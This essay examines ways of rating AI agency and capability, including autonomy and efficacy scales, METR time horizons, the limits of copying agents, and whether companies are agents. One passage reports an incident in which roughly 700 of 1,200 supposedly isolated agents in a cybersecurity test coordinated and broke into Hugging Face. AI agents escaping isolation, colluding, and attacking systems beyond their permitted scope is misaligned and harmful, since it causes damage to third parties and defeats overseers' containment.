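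The two systems are probably not equal in any other sense, since the hospital system could kill people, whereas the vacuum cleaner could break a vase. Their scores match because every cell in the matrix, except where the agent only observes, equals the rank of the impact (1, 2 or 3) plus the rank of the environment (0, 1 or 2). One step towards the physical world therefore cancels one step down in impact. If a physical environment counted as 3 instead of 2, the vacuum cleaner would score 4 and the hospital system 3. If the impact ranks were 1, 3 and 5 instead, the hospital system would score 4 and the vacuum cleaner 3.

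The definitions give no reason to prefer one of these versions, but the matrix does support the order along each row and column. For any given impact, for example, acting directly on the physical world is more consequential than acting on a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guides for use before deployment. They accept that the weights may need to change and that speed, scale or reversibility could be added.

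Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring causal impact by *empowerment*. This measure, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, captures how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Suppose an agent has four buttons. If each one reliably produces a different result, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons do the same thing, only three results are possible and its empowerment drops to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If no button does anything, its empowerment is 0. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1 and place the boundaries between constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact at 0.33 and 0.67.

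Empowerment depends on how many results an agent can produce, regardless of how much they matter. An agent that can choose among 1,000 wallpapers has about 10 bits of empowerment, while one that can only choose whether to launch a missile has 1. An efficacy score therefore still needs something like the environment rows, and someone has to judge how consequential each environment is.

The three environments also don't clearly cover some software agents. One that transfers money or deletes a company's records isn't acting in a simulation, touching a physical object or relying on a person to carry out its decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in the mediated row, but noted that it could act more directly by operating a computer. Many newer agents work mostly this way, so the scale is least clear for a very common case.

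### Four older systems and a current one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems. The last row is only a rough estimate for Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, based on their descriptions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
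| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Luna (estimate) | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

AlphaGo chooses every move itself but gets an autonomy level of only A.3, because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. It would score higher if the task were just playing Go, so the autonomy level depends on how the task is defined. ChatGPT-3.5 waits for a prompt, needs someone to check its answers, and affects the world only through the people who read them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could carry out longer series of actions and control a browser. The Waymo car drives without a human but may ask for remote help in unusual situations. It balances safety, speed and comfort, and its generality is low because it only drives.

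Three of these systems are now old: AlphaGo dates from 2016, ChatGPT-3.5 from 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. Luna is a more current example, though stronger models than the one it runs on now exist. It sets prices and orders stock without asking, which suggests A.4, but people reviewed its recommendation to dismiss a worker, which suggests A.3. It has made lasting changes to a real shop, both through people it hired and by spending money directly. Its efficacy is E.3 if we call its environment mediated and E.4 if we treat direct purchases like physical action. Running a business involves many competing subgoals (GC.4), though Luna's failure to apply its own attendance policy suggests that it doesn't always keep track of them. Running a shop doesn't test whether Luna can succeed in most domains of human thought, which G.4 would require.

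At the low end of these ranges, Luna's profile is identical to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although an agent that has run a shop for months seems much more capable than a model that can operate a browser. Each level is so wide that a system can improve a lot without reaching the next, and the levels describe what sort of thing a system can do more than how reliably it does it. To measure goal complexity more finely, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete with the effort the same tasks take people.

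A profile is also specific to a deployment rather than a model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that adding memory lets a model pursue longer-term goals, and that releasing it to hundreds of millions of users sharply raises its efficacy. They recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment, but don't settle how much an agent can change before it counts as a different agent with a new profile.

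Scores from different frameworks are not interchangeable, even when the dimensions have the same name, so combining them in one database would mix up different properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because it can influence what people think and decide. Dung holds that a language model without added tools lacks even minimal efficacy, since a person has to act on its text. He also holds that ChatGPT lacks minimal autonomy because it doesn't start its own behaviour, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 2 for autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition.

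### Autonomy as a design choice

The autonomy levels in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework describe what a system *can* do without its principal, so a more capable system tends to score higher. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user. They set out five levels based on the user's role, from operator to observer. They argue that a developer can choose the level independently of the agent's capability and its environment.

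The research agent in their example keeps the same model and tools at every level, but the user's controls differ. At level 2, the user can edit the agent's plan directly and take over any part of the work. At level 3, she can pause the agent and request changes, but she may not be able to take over. A level 3 agent might ask her what the final report should look like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it. At level 5, she can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

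The example shows that a very capable agent can have little autonomy. The reverse is less convincing, because an incompetent agent at level 5 would operate without help but get little done. Feng and colleagues accept that such an agent is suited only to simple, well-defined tasks. Capability therefore limits which levels of autonomy are useful but doesn't determine an agent's level.

A developer's choice also doesn't guarantee how much autonomy an agent has in practice. Feng and colleagues worry that the user of a level 4 agent may stop paying attention and approve everything. The agent would then make nearly all its decisions alone, much like one at level 5. A level 4 agent may also misjudge which actions are important enough to need approval.

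The test that Feng and colleagues propose also depends on an agent's capability. In an *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a user joins in and gives only approvals (level 4), then advice (level 3), and so on until the agent reaches that rate. Suppose the required rate is 80%, and an agent scores 55% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice. It would count as level 3. If the developer then installed a better model that scored 82% alone, the agent would move to level 5, even though the rest of its design, including every control available to the user, stayed the same. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is useful to know but different from how much freedom its developer gave it.

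### Why the scores don't add up

People often want a single overall score. Suppose system X scores 4 on autonomy, 2 on efficacy, 4 on goal complexity and 2 on generality, and system Y scores 2, 5, 2 and 3 on the same dimensions. X could be software that plans and runs long engineering simulations by itself. Y could be a system that controls a town's power supply and answers customers' letters, with an operator always ready to take over.

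| Rule | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Add, with efficacy counted twice | 14 | 17 | Y |
| Add, with goal complexity counted twice | 16 | 14 | X |
| Multiply the scores | 64 | 60 | X |
| Take the highest score | 4 | 5 | Y |

The tie in the first row results from equal weights, which assume that one more level of generality is worth exactly as much as one more level of efficacy. That assumption needs to be justified, as any other choice of weights would.

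Better weights would not be enough, because the levels are ordinal, so totals and averages can depend on how we label them. If we called the top level of efficacy 10 instead of 5, Y's total would be 17. If we instead relabelled the top two levels of goal complexity as 8 and 9, X's total would be 16 and Y's would still be 12. Adding scores makes sense only if a step on one scale always equals a fixed number of steps on another, which isn't true of these levels. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, for example, the step from 2 to 3 can remove the user's ability to take over, while the step from 4 to 5 can matter very little. They note that an agent able to earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.

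Adding the scores also fails when one of them is 0. A system with full autonomy, unbounded goals and complete generality that can only observe would score 5, 0, 5 and 5. Its total of 15 is higher than X's or Y's, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something unable to influence its environment isn't an agent. Multiplying the scores would give this system a 0, which seems more sensible, but multiplication depends on the labels just as much as addition does.

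### Ranking without adding

Dung's rule for "more agency" avoids these problems because it only compares scores on the same dimension. X ranks above Y if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This gives a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. If X has more autonomy and Y has more efficacy, for example, the rule ranks neither above the other.

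The partial ordering keeps exactly those rankings that don't depend on the choice of weights. If system X scores at least as high as system Y on every dimension and higher on at least one, X has the larger total under any positive weights and any numbering of the levels that preserves their order. If each system leads on some dimension, we can rank either one first by giving enough weight to a dimension where it leads.

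This rule leaves many pairs unranked. Among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems, it ranks three of the six pairs, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car above AlphaGo. It can't rank ChatGPT-3.5 against AlphaGo, or the Waymo car against either language model. Simple totals would put the car ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 14 to 13, but counting generality three times would put Claude ahead by 19 to 18.

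We can't estimate how often two systems are unranked from four systems picked for their variety. As a benchmark, suppose that all six levels are equally likely on each of four dimensions and that the dimensions are unrelated. The chance that one system is at least as high as another on a given dimension is 21/36, or 7/12. The chance that it is at least as high on all four is (7/12)⁴, or about 11.6%. Doubling this to cover both directions, then subtracting the tiny chance of identical profiles, which the doubling counts twice, gives about 23%. The other 77% of pairs are unranked. With five dimensions, about 87% are unranked. Real dimensions are probably somewhat related, which would reduce the share of unranked pairs. If they rose in perfect step, every pair would be ranked or tied.

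Adding a dimension can undo the ranking of a pair, but it can never rank a pair that was unranked. A company that didn't want its product ranked above a rival's could therefore propose a new dimension on which its product scores lower than the rival's. Whoever maintains the list of dimensions needs a reason for each one that doesn't depend on which products it favours.

An unranked pair can still be compared for a particular purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect autonomy with how closely people should monitor a system, efficacy with how much material harm it could do, goal complexity with how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want, and generality with how many kinds of work it could take over. X would be harder to check, but Y could do more damage. An inspector with time for only one visit still has to decide whether the difficulty of checking or the potential damage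 matters more.

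## Measuring capability against one person, a group or an organisation

An inspector can compare two AI systems without measuring either against a person. But someone deciding whether to use or restrict an AI system usually wants to know whether it could do the work of one employee, a team of ten or a company of 50,000. Researchers have proposed several scales based on human performance, but many stop at the level of the best individual.

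### Scales that stop at the individual

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rated AI systems by performance and generality. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range, including learning new skills. The example systems are from the 2023 paper.

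| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
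| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as "most". *Defining AI Agents* reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that using two columns makes generality a binary property.

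The bigger limitation for comparing AI with organisations is that level 5, the top level, doesn't distinguish between outperforming every individual and outperforming a large organisation. A system slightly better than the best aircraft engineer at every part of her job would be at level 5, and so would one that could design an airliner faster than a manufacturer with 10,000 engineers. Finer percentiles wouldn't separate them, because both would already outperform 100% of individuals.

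*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower ceiling, at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It expresses a system's progress towards that ceiling as a percentage, to which ten abilities contribute up to 10% each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of ability tests.

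| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

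These scores are too old to describe current models, but they show how the total score works. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a model that solved famous open problems would gain no extra marks. A model with full marks on everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it would forget each customer as soon as the conversation ended. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and they say they are measuring human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI. Their percentage therefore can't show whether a system could replace a company.

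*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a successor to "Levels of AGI" also from Google DeepMind, proposes assessing ten abilities separately and reporting the share of people a system outperforms on each. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, rather than adults with the relevant skill. This choice can greatly affect the result. A system that translates Finnish as well as an average professional translator would be at the 50th percentile of translators but probably above the 99th percentile of adults in most countries.

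### Adding time and group size

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested comparing AI with people working under a time limit. He called a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI would beat them at answering questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI at taking exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects. Ngo expected longer tasks to be harder for AI, partly because staying coherent over a long period is difficult and partly because training on long tasks takes more computing power and calendar time.

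Adding group size removes the upper limit of the scale in "Levels of AGI". A (*t*,*n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together on a task for time *t*. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year. A (*t*,1)-AGI also meets a stricter standard than a *t*-AGI, because it has to beat every individual rather than just most experts.

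It may be impossible to rank two systems on this scale, as with agentic profiles. One system could beat 100 people given a day but lose to a single person given a month. Testing is also expensive for large values of *n*. Paying 10,000 people $50 an hour for a 2,000-hour working year would cost $1 billion for one comparison, so comparisons of this size will probably rely on estimates from what real organisations have achieved.

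Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. An AI at the top level can do the work of an organisation, but organisations range from a bakery with three staff to Toyota. On a generous reading, Luna already does much of the work of an organisation by running a shop with two employees, though nobody would call it an innovator. The levels may therefore not be a ranking, unless "organisation" means something much larger than a shop.

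*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes three ways to exceed human ability. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds so that the whole far outperforms any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and much better, in the way that people think better than chimpanzees. A (*t*,*n*) score doesn't show which of these a system has. At 1,000 times human speed, a program can do a year's work in about nine hours, and so can a large team if the work divides neatly. But neither would help with a problem that no human could solve in any amount of time.

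Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, give approximate values for *t* and *n*. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The system should also take at most a tenth of the time. The experts may use only technology from 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it do the task. Unlike most real groups, the imagined group can also hand the whole job to its best member, so adding people never makes it worse. Because this threshold is so high, Genewein and colleagues don't have to decide whether millions of copies of an AI are one system or many.

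Superintelligence also has a statistical definition. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), the top level requires a system to beat teams of experts in every family of tasks tested. The margin in each family is the difference in average quality divided by its standard error, and a margin of 2 would be enough. This makes lucky wins unlikely, but the result still depends on which experts are on the teams.

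### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements of something like *t*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR computes it in four steps:

1. People with relevant skills attempt the tasks, most of which involve software. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.
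2. The model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. Suppose *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 0.6. The model should then succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only about 48 minutes. None of these figures is the time the model itself takes, which could be much shorter.

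In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its own tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Its June figure for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is disputed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

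The error range is wide even for horizons that the tasks can measure. People differ greatly in how long they take, and METR treats the average for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 16 hours could mean anything from about 7 to 37 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single reading. An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend, for example if METR had used stronger experts for the harder tasks.

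Equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

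Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to the October figures, using the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is far below 16 hours, though the estimate is rough, relies on a company's own data and covers different models from METR's. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to mark them. OpenAI's figures fit that explanation, though staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve.

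We can learn much less about *n* than about *t* from METR's horizons. A 2,000-hour project might take one person a year or 50 people a week. Beating the 50 people means finishing within the week, which depends on how well the work divides. Some jobs are also impossible for one person at any speed, such as an operation that needs a surgeon and an anaesthetist in the same room. Ngo thought people could almost always break projects longer than a year into smaller tasks. If so, a long horizon would make a large *n* easier to reach, but someone or something would still have to divide the work and combine the results.

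METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. A developer who waits an hour for each of ten agents may have spent less than ten hours, because the waits can overlap.

### What a thousand copies can do

A company can copy an AI system that matches one engineer. But 1,000 copies won't finish a project 1,000 times faster if some steps have to wait for others. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl's formula gives the limit:

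speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here *s* is the share of the work that must be done in sequence and *N* is the number of workers. If *s* is 10%, 1,000 copies give a speedup of 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000), or about 9.9 times. A million copies would still give slightly less than 10 times, because the sequential tenth of the work would take just as long.

The formula also applies to people, so 1,000 engineers are at most 9.9 times as fast as one. The two groups differ in how much time coordination takes. The table is for a 10,000-hour project with 1,000 hours of sequential work, where each worker adds a fixed amount of time to the schedule for briefings, questions and merging results. It gives the speed-up over one person working alone without that overhead.

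| Workers | No coordination cost | 36 seconds per worker | 1 hour per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

A team of 10,000 takes longer than one person would if coordination takes an hour per worker, but is still nine times faster if it takes 36 seconds. Both figures are invented, but there is some reason to expect AIs to need less coordination time than people. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI's memories can be copied exactly, so a new copy doesn't need weeks of training, and that identical systems can share what they learn very quickly. But agents can misread instructions and pass on each other's mistakes, and somebody has to check the result. A human organisation also has much of its coordination in place already, through managers, habits and people who know whom to ask.

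Faster thinking can shorten the sequential part of a task, which extra copies cannot. If each copy also works ten times faster than a person, 1,000 copies are 99 times faster than one person, rather than 9.9 times. The full gain depends on the sequential part consisting of thinking. A drug trial with a six-month follow-up takes at least six months, however fast the researchers think.

Recent figures from Anthropic show a similar gap between workers and the organisation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive on average. But scores for the company's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Amdahl's formula would give 1.9 if AI made about 52% of the work 12 times faster and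 left the rest unchanged.

That calculation shouldn't carry much weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which assessed Anthropic between August and October 2026, considered the staff polls very weak evidence. Benchmark scores aren't a fixed project either, and AI was already helping before October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the assessment.

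### How groups of people and groups of agents perform

Experiments on people mostly favour groups, but with limits that the arithmetic of copies leaves out. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects several:

- Shaw (1932) gave reasoning problems to individuals and groups of four. On problems that anyone could solve, groups succeeded much more often. On the two that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the person who had made the suggestion usually caught the mistake.
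- Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better at solving crosswords but not at writing them.
- Taylor and Faust (1952) had people play a version of twenty questions. Pairs and groups of four both beat individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs.
- Woolley and colleagues (2010) found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This depended more on how well the members coordinated than on their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member.

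These were small groups doing short tasks, so their results are weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees. Large organisations have other advantages, such as specialisation and greater capacity. A hospital can treat many more illnesses than any one of its doctors, and ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one.

An organisation can nevertheless make decisions that an ordinary observer recognises as bad. One reply to the AI Impacts article cites this as a reason why companies aren't superintelligences. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom many investors had long thought a bad choice. "As capable as an organisation" is therefore a high standard for the amount and variety of work done, but sometimes quite a low one for judgement.

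Groups also gain accuracy because their members make different mistakes, and AI copies may lose this benefit. Gordon (1924) found that the average of a group's guesses at an object's weight was better than individual guesses, and that larger groups did better. If guesses have a standard deviation of *σ* and the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average is

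σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If *σ* is 10 kg and people's errors are unrelated, averaging 25 estimates reduces the typical error to 2 kg. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, averaging 25 estimates reduces it only to 7.2 kg, and averaging 1,000 only to 7.1 kg. Copies of one model have had the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand of them could estimate something less accurately than 25 people who make different mistakes.

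There is less evidence on large groups of AI agents, and the most striking case was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hundreds of agents can evidently coordinate without anyone arranging it, but these counts don't show how much more capable 700 agents were than ten would have been.

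Other evidence comes mainly from developers describing their own work. Genewein and colleagues cite a report by Jarred Sumner, the creator of the programming tool Bun, that he used AI to move a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also cite OpenAI's report that AI had found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could give an ordinary user extra control over a computer. Both would normally be work for a team. To turn either into a value of *n*, we would need to know how many people could have done the same work in the same time, and how much help the AI had.

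Spending on agents also doesn't show whether they are as capable as one person, a group or an organisation, because agents, like a large department, can cost a lot and achieve little. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures measure the cost of the work and not its results.

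### When abilities are uneven

A person who can write a large program can almost certainly lay a table, so we can infer a lot about her from a few tests. We can't do the same with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its abilities as "jagged": AI systems can do a wide range of well-defined tasks, but simple errors can derail them during longer projects, and at the time of the report they couldn't control robots well enough to do housework. A system might therefore match a software company at moving code between languages and still be unable to lay a table, which a ten-year-old can do. Calling it "below child level" would be even more misleading than calling it "organisation-level", which would suggest abilities it doesn't have.

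Ability also varies within a single field. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved starting it and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

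Mineault (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggests that this happens because training data record what people do but reveal little about some of the brain functions behind it. If so, more data of the same kind might not close the gaps. This is a hypothesis, and a gap could still close with the next model for some other reason.

Uneven capability is most harmful when users can't predict where the gaps are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in wording or formatting can turn success into failure. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made them worse at others that looked similar.

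Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. System A has a 90% chance of success on each step. System B always succeeds on nine steps and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%. Working alone, A completes the project 35% of the time and B never does. But if someone knows which step B can't do and does it herself, the project succeeds every time. Doing one step for A raises its chance only to 39%. Scores for each step would show this difference between the systems, but an average doesn't.

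A thousand copies of B still fail at the tenth step, because copying a system doesn't add abilities it lacks. A human organisation can hire someone who is good at that step. This is a serious problem for treating *n* copies of a human-level system as equal to *n* people, since much of an organisation's strength comes from having members with different abilities. A developer could combine different models, or give a model tools that make up for its weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in such cases, including its built-in tools, although they accept that this is a little like crediting someone with more intelligence because she has a calculator.

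The objection is therefore strong against a single overall level and much weaker against a comparison limited to one kind of work. Morris and colleagues recommended that developers report the mixture of levels that a model reaches on different tasks, and (*t*,*n*) scores could work the same way, with separate values for programming, negotiation and running a warehouse. The relevant value depends on the decision. A bank worried about being hacked needs to know whether a system can match a team of 50 hackers, and the system's weakness at unrelated physical tasks doesn't reduce that risk. Someone who wants the system to replace a 50-person company should look first at its lowest score among the abilities the company needs.

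## Organisations as actors and companies run by AI agents

Comparing an AI system with a 50-person company treats the company as a single actor with its own abilities. People often talk about companies this way, as when they say that Toyota plans to build a factory or that a bank broke its promise. Such sentences may be literally true, or they may only be shorthand for what managers and employees do. If companies have aims and judgements of their own, people already have long experience of living with powerful non-human agents.

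### How a company makes a decision

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can act intentionally because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". The structure consists of an organisation chart that sets out who decides what, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's own. One of his examples was an oil company whose executives vote to join a uranium cartel.

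Suppose three directors of a chain of shops vote to open a new branch. One wants to run it, one owes a colleague a favour, and one wants the meeting to end. The minutes give the reason as the company's written policy of expanding wherever the population is growing. On French's view, the company opens the branch because the area is growing, although none of the directors voted for that reason. If they had agreed on the same plan in a bar, it would have been only their private opinion, because the company's rules don't recognise informal agreements.

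Rules like these attribute acts to a company, but lawyers could write the same rules for an entity with no mind. A shell company, for example, "decides" to sell a building when somebody signs the right form. Showing that companies are agents also requires a reason to think that their structure produces something like beliefs and goals.

### Why a group's view can differ from its members' votes

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can itself be an agent. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on both. It must also be reasonably consistent, because an agent can't act sensibly on beliefs that contradict each other. An organised group that meets these conditions is a group agent, with aims and judgements of its own.

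Consistency is surprisingly hard for groups. Suppose a committee will open a branch if and only if there are enough customers and the rent is affordable.

| Member | P: enough customers? | Q: affordable rent? | P and Q: open the branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Every member is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". The committee can't act on all three results, so it needs a procedure that does more than count votes:

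- It could vote on P and Q separately and draw the conclusion. It would then open the branch, although two of its three members are against doing so.
- It could vote only on the conclusion. It would then not open the branch, but it would have no view about what was wrong. If the landlord asked whether a lower rent would help, the committee would have no answer.
- It could treat earlier decisions as binding. If it accepted P in January and Q in February, it would have to open the branch in March. If it accepted P in January and rejected "P and Q" in February, it would have to reject Q in March, although two members accept Q.

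The same people with the same opinions can therefore produce different group views, depending on the procedure and the order of the votes.

This contradiction isn't rare. If each member independently has an equal chance of holding any of the four combinations of views on P and Q, a three-member committee has 4³ = 64 equally likely patterns. The contradiction arises when one member accepts both, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. That covers 3! = 6 patterns, or about 9% of the total. In a very large committee, the figure approaches 25%. P and Q each win a majority half the time, so both win a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both, so the committee nearly always rejects the conclusion that both are true. Real members share evidence and tend to agree more than this, which usually makes the contradiction less common.

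List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure always gives a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it also accepts any consistent opinions from members, gives all members equal weight, and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. A group that wants to stay consistent normally gives up the last condition and lets its view on one question depend on its views on others. Its views still depend on its members, but nobody can work out the group's view on a proposition just by asking the members about that proposition.

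### Do only the members act?

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, rejected this view in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003). He argued that someone is morally responsible for an act only if she formed the intention and carried it out with her own body. A company has no body, so its employees carry out all its plans, and each could have refused. Velasquez also feared that blaming companies would let guilty managers escape blame while innocent shareholders and workers suffered.

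Listing what each member wanted doesn't explain the committee's decision. If the committee votes on P and Q separately, it opens a branch that two of its three members oppose and that the third could not have opened alone. Velasquez could answer that the members all intended to follow the procedure, and that this intention and their votes fully explain the result. That seems right, and List and Pettit agree that nothing happens in a company without individuals. But a supplier who knew only the company's policies and past decisions could predict what it would do, even after every director had been replaced by someone with different motives. On Dennett's view of agency, this predictability is a good reason to treat the company as an agent.

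Velasquez fears that blaming a company could let guilty managers escape. List and Pettit hold that a company and its members can both be responsible, so blaming the company need not reduce anyone else's blame. In practice, though, prosecutors with limited time may still settle for fining the company instead of pursuing its managers.

### Companies as a model for AI

List applied this account to software in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argued that companies and some AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, and that they raise similar questions about responsibility and rights. A company is fit to bear responsibility if it can make judgements about right and wrong, has the relevant information and controls what it does. List suggested that society could demand the same of AI systems before trusting them with high-stakes decisions.

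If companies are agents, an agent doesn't need a brain or a single living body. For anyone who accepts corporate agency, this undermines the common argument that AI can't be an agent because software isn't human. It won't persuade enactivists, who would require a company to maintain itself and have norms of its own before counting it as an agent.

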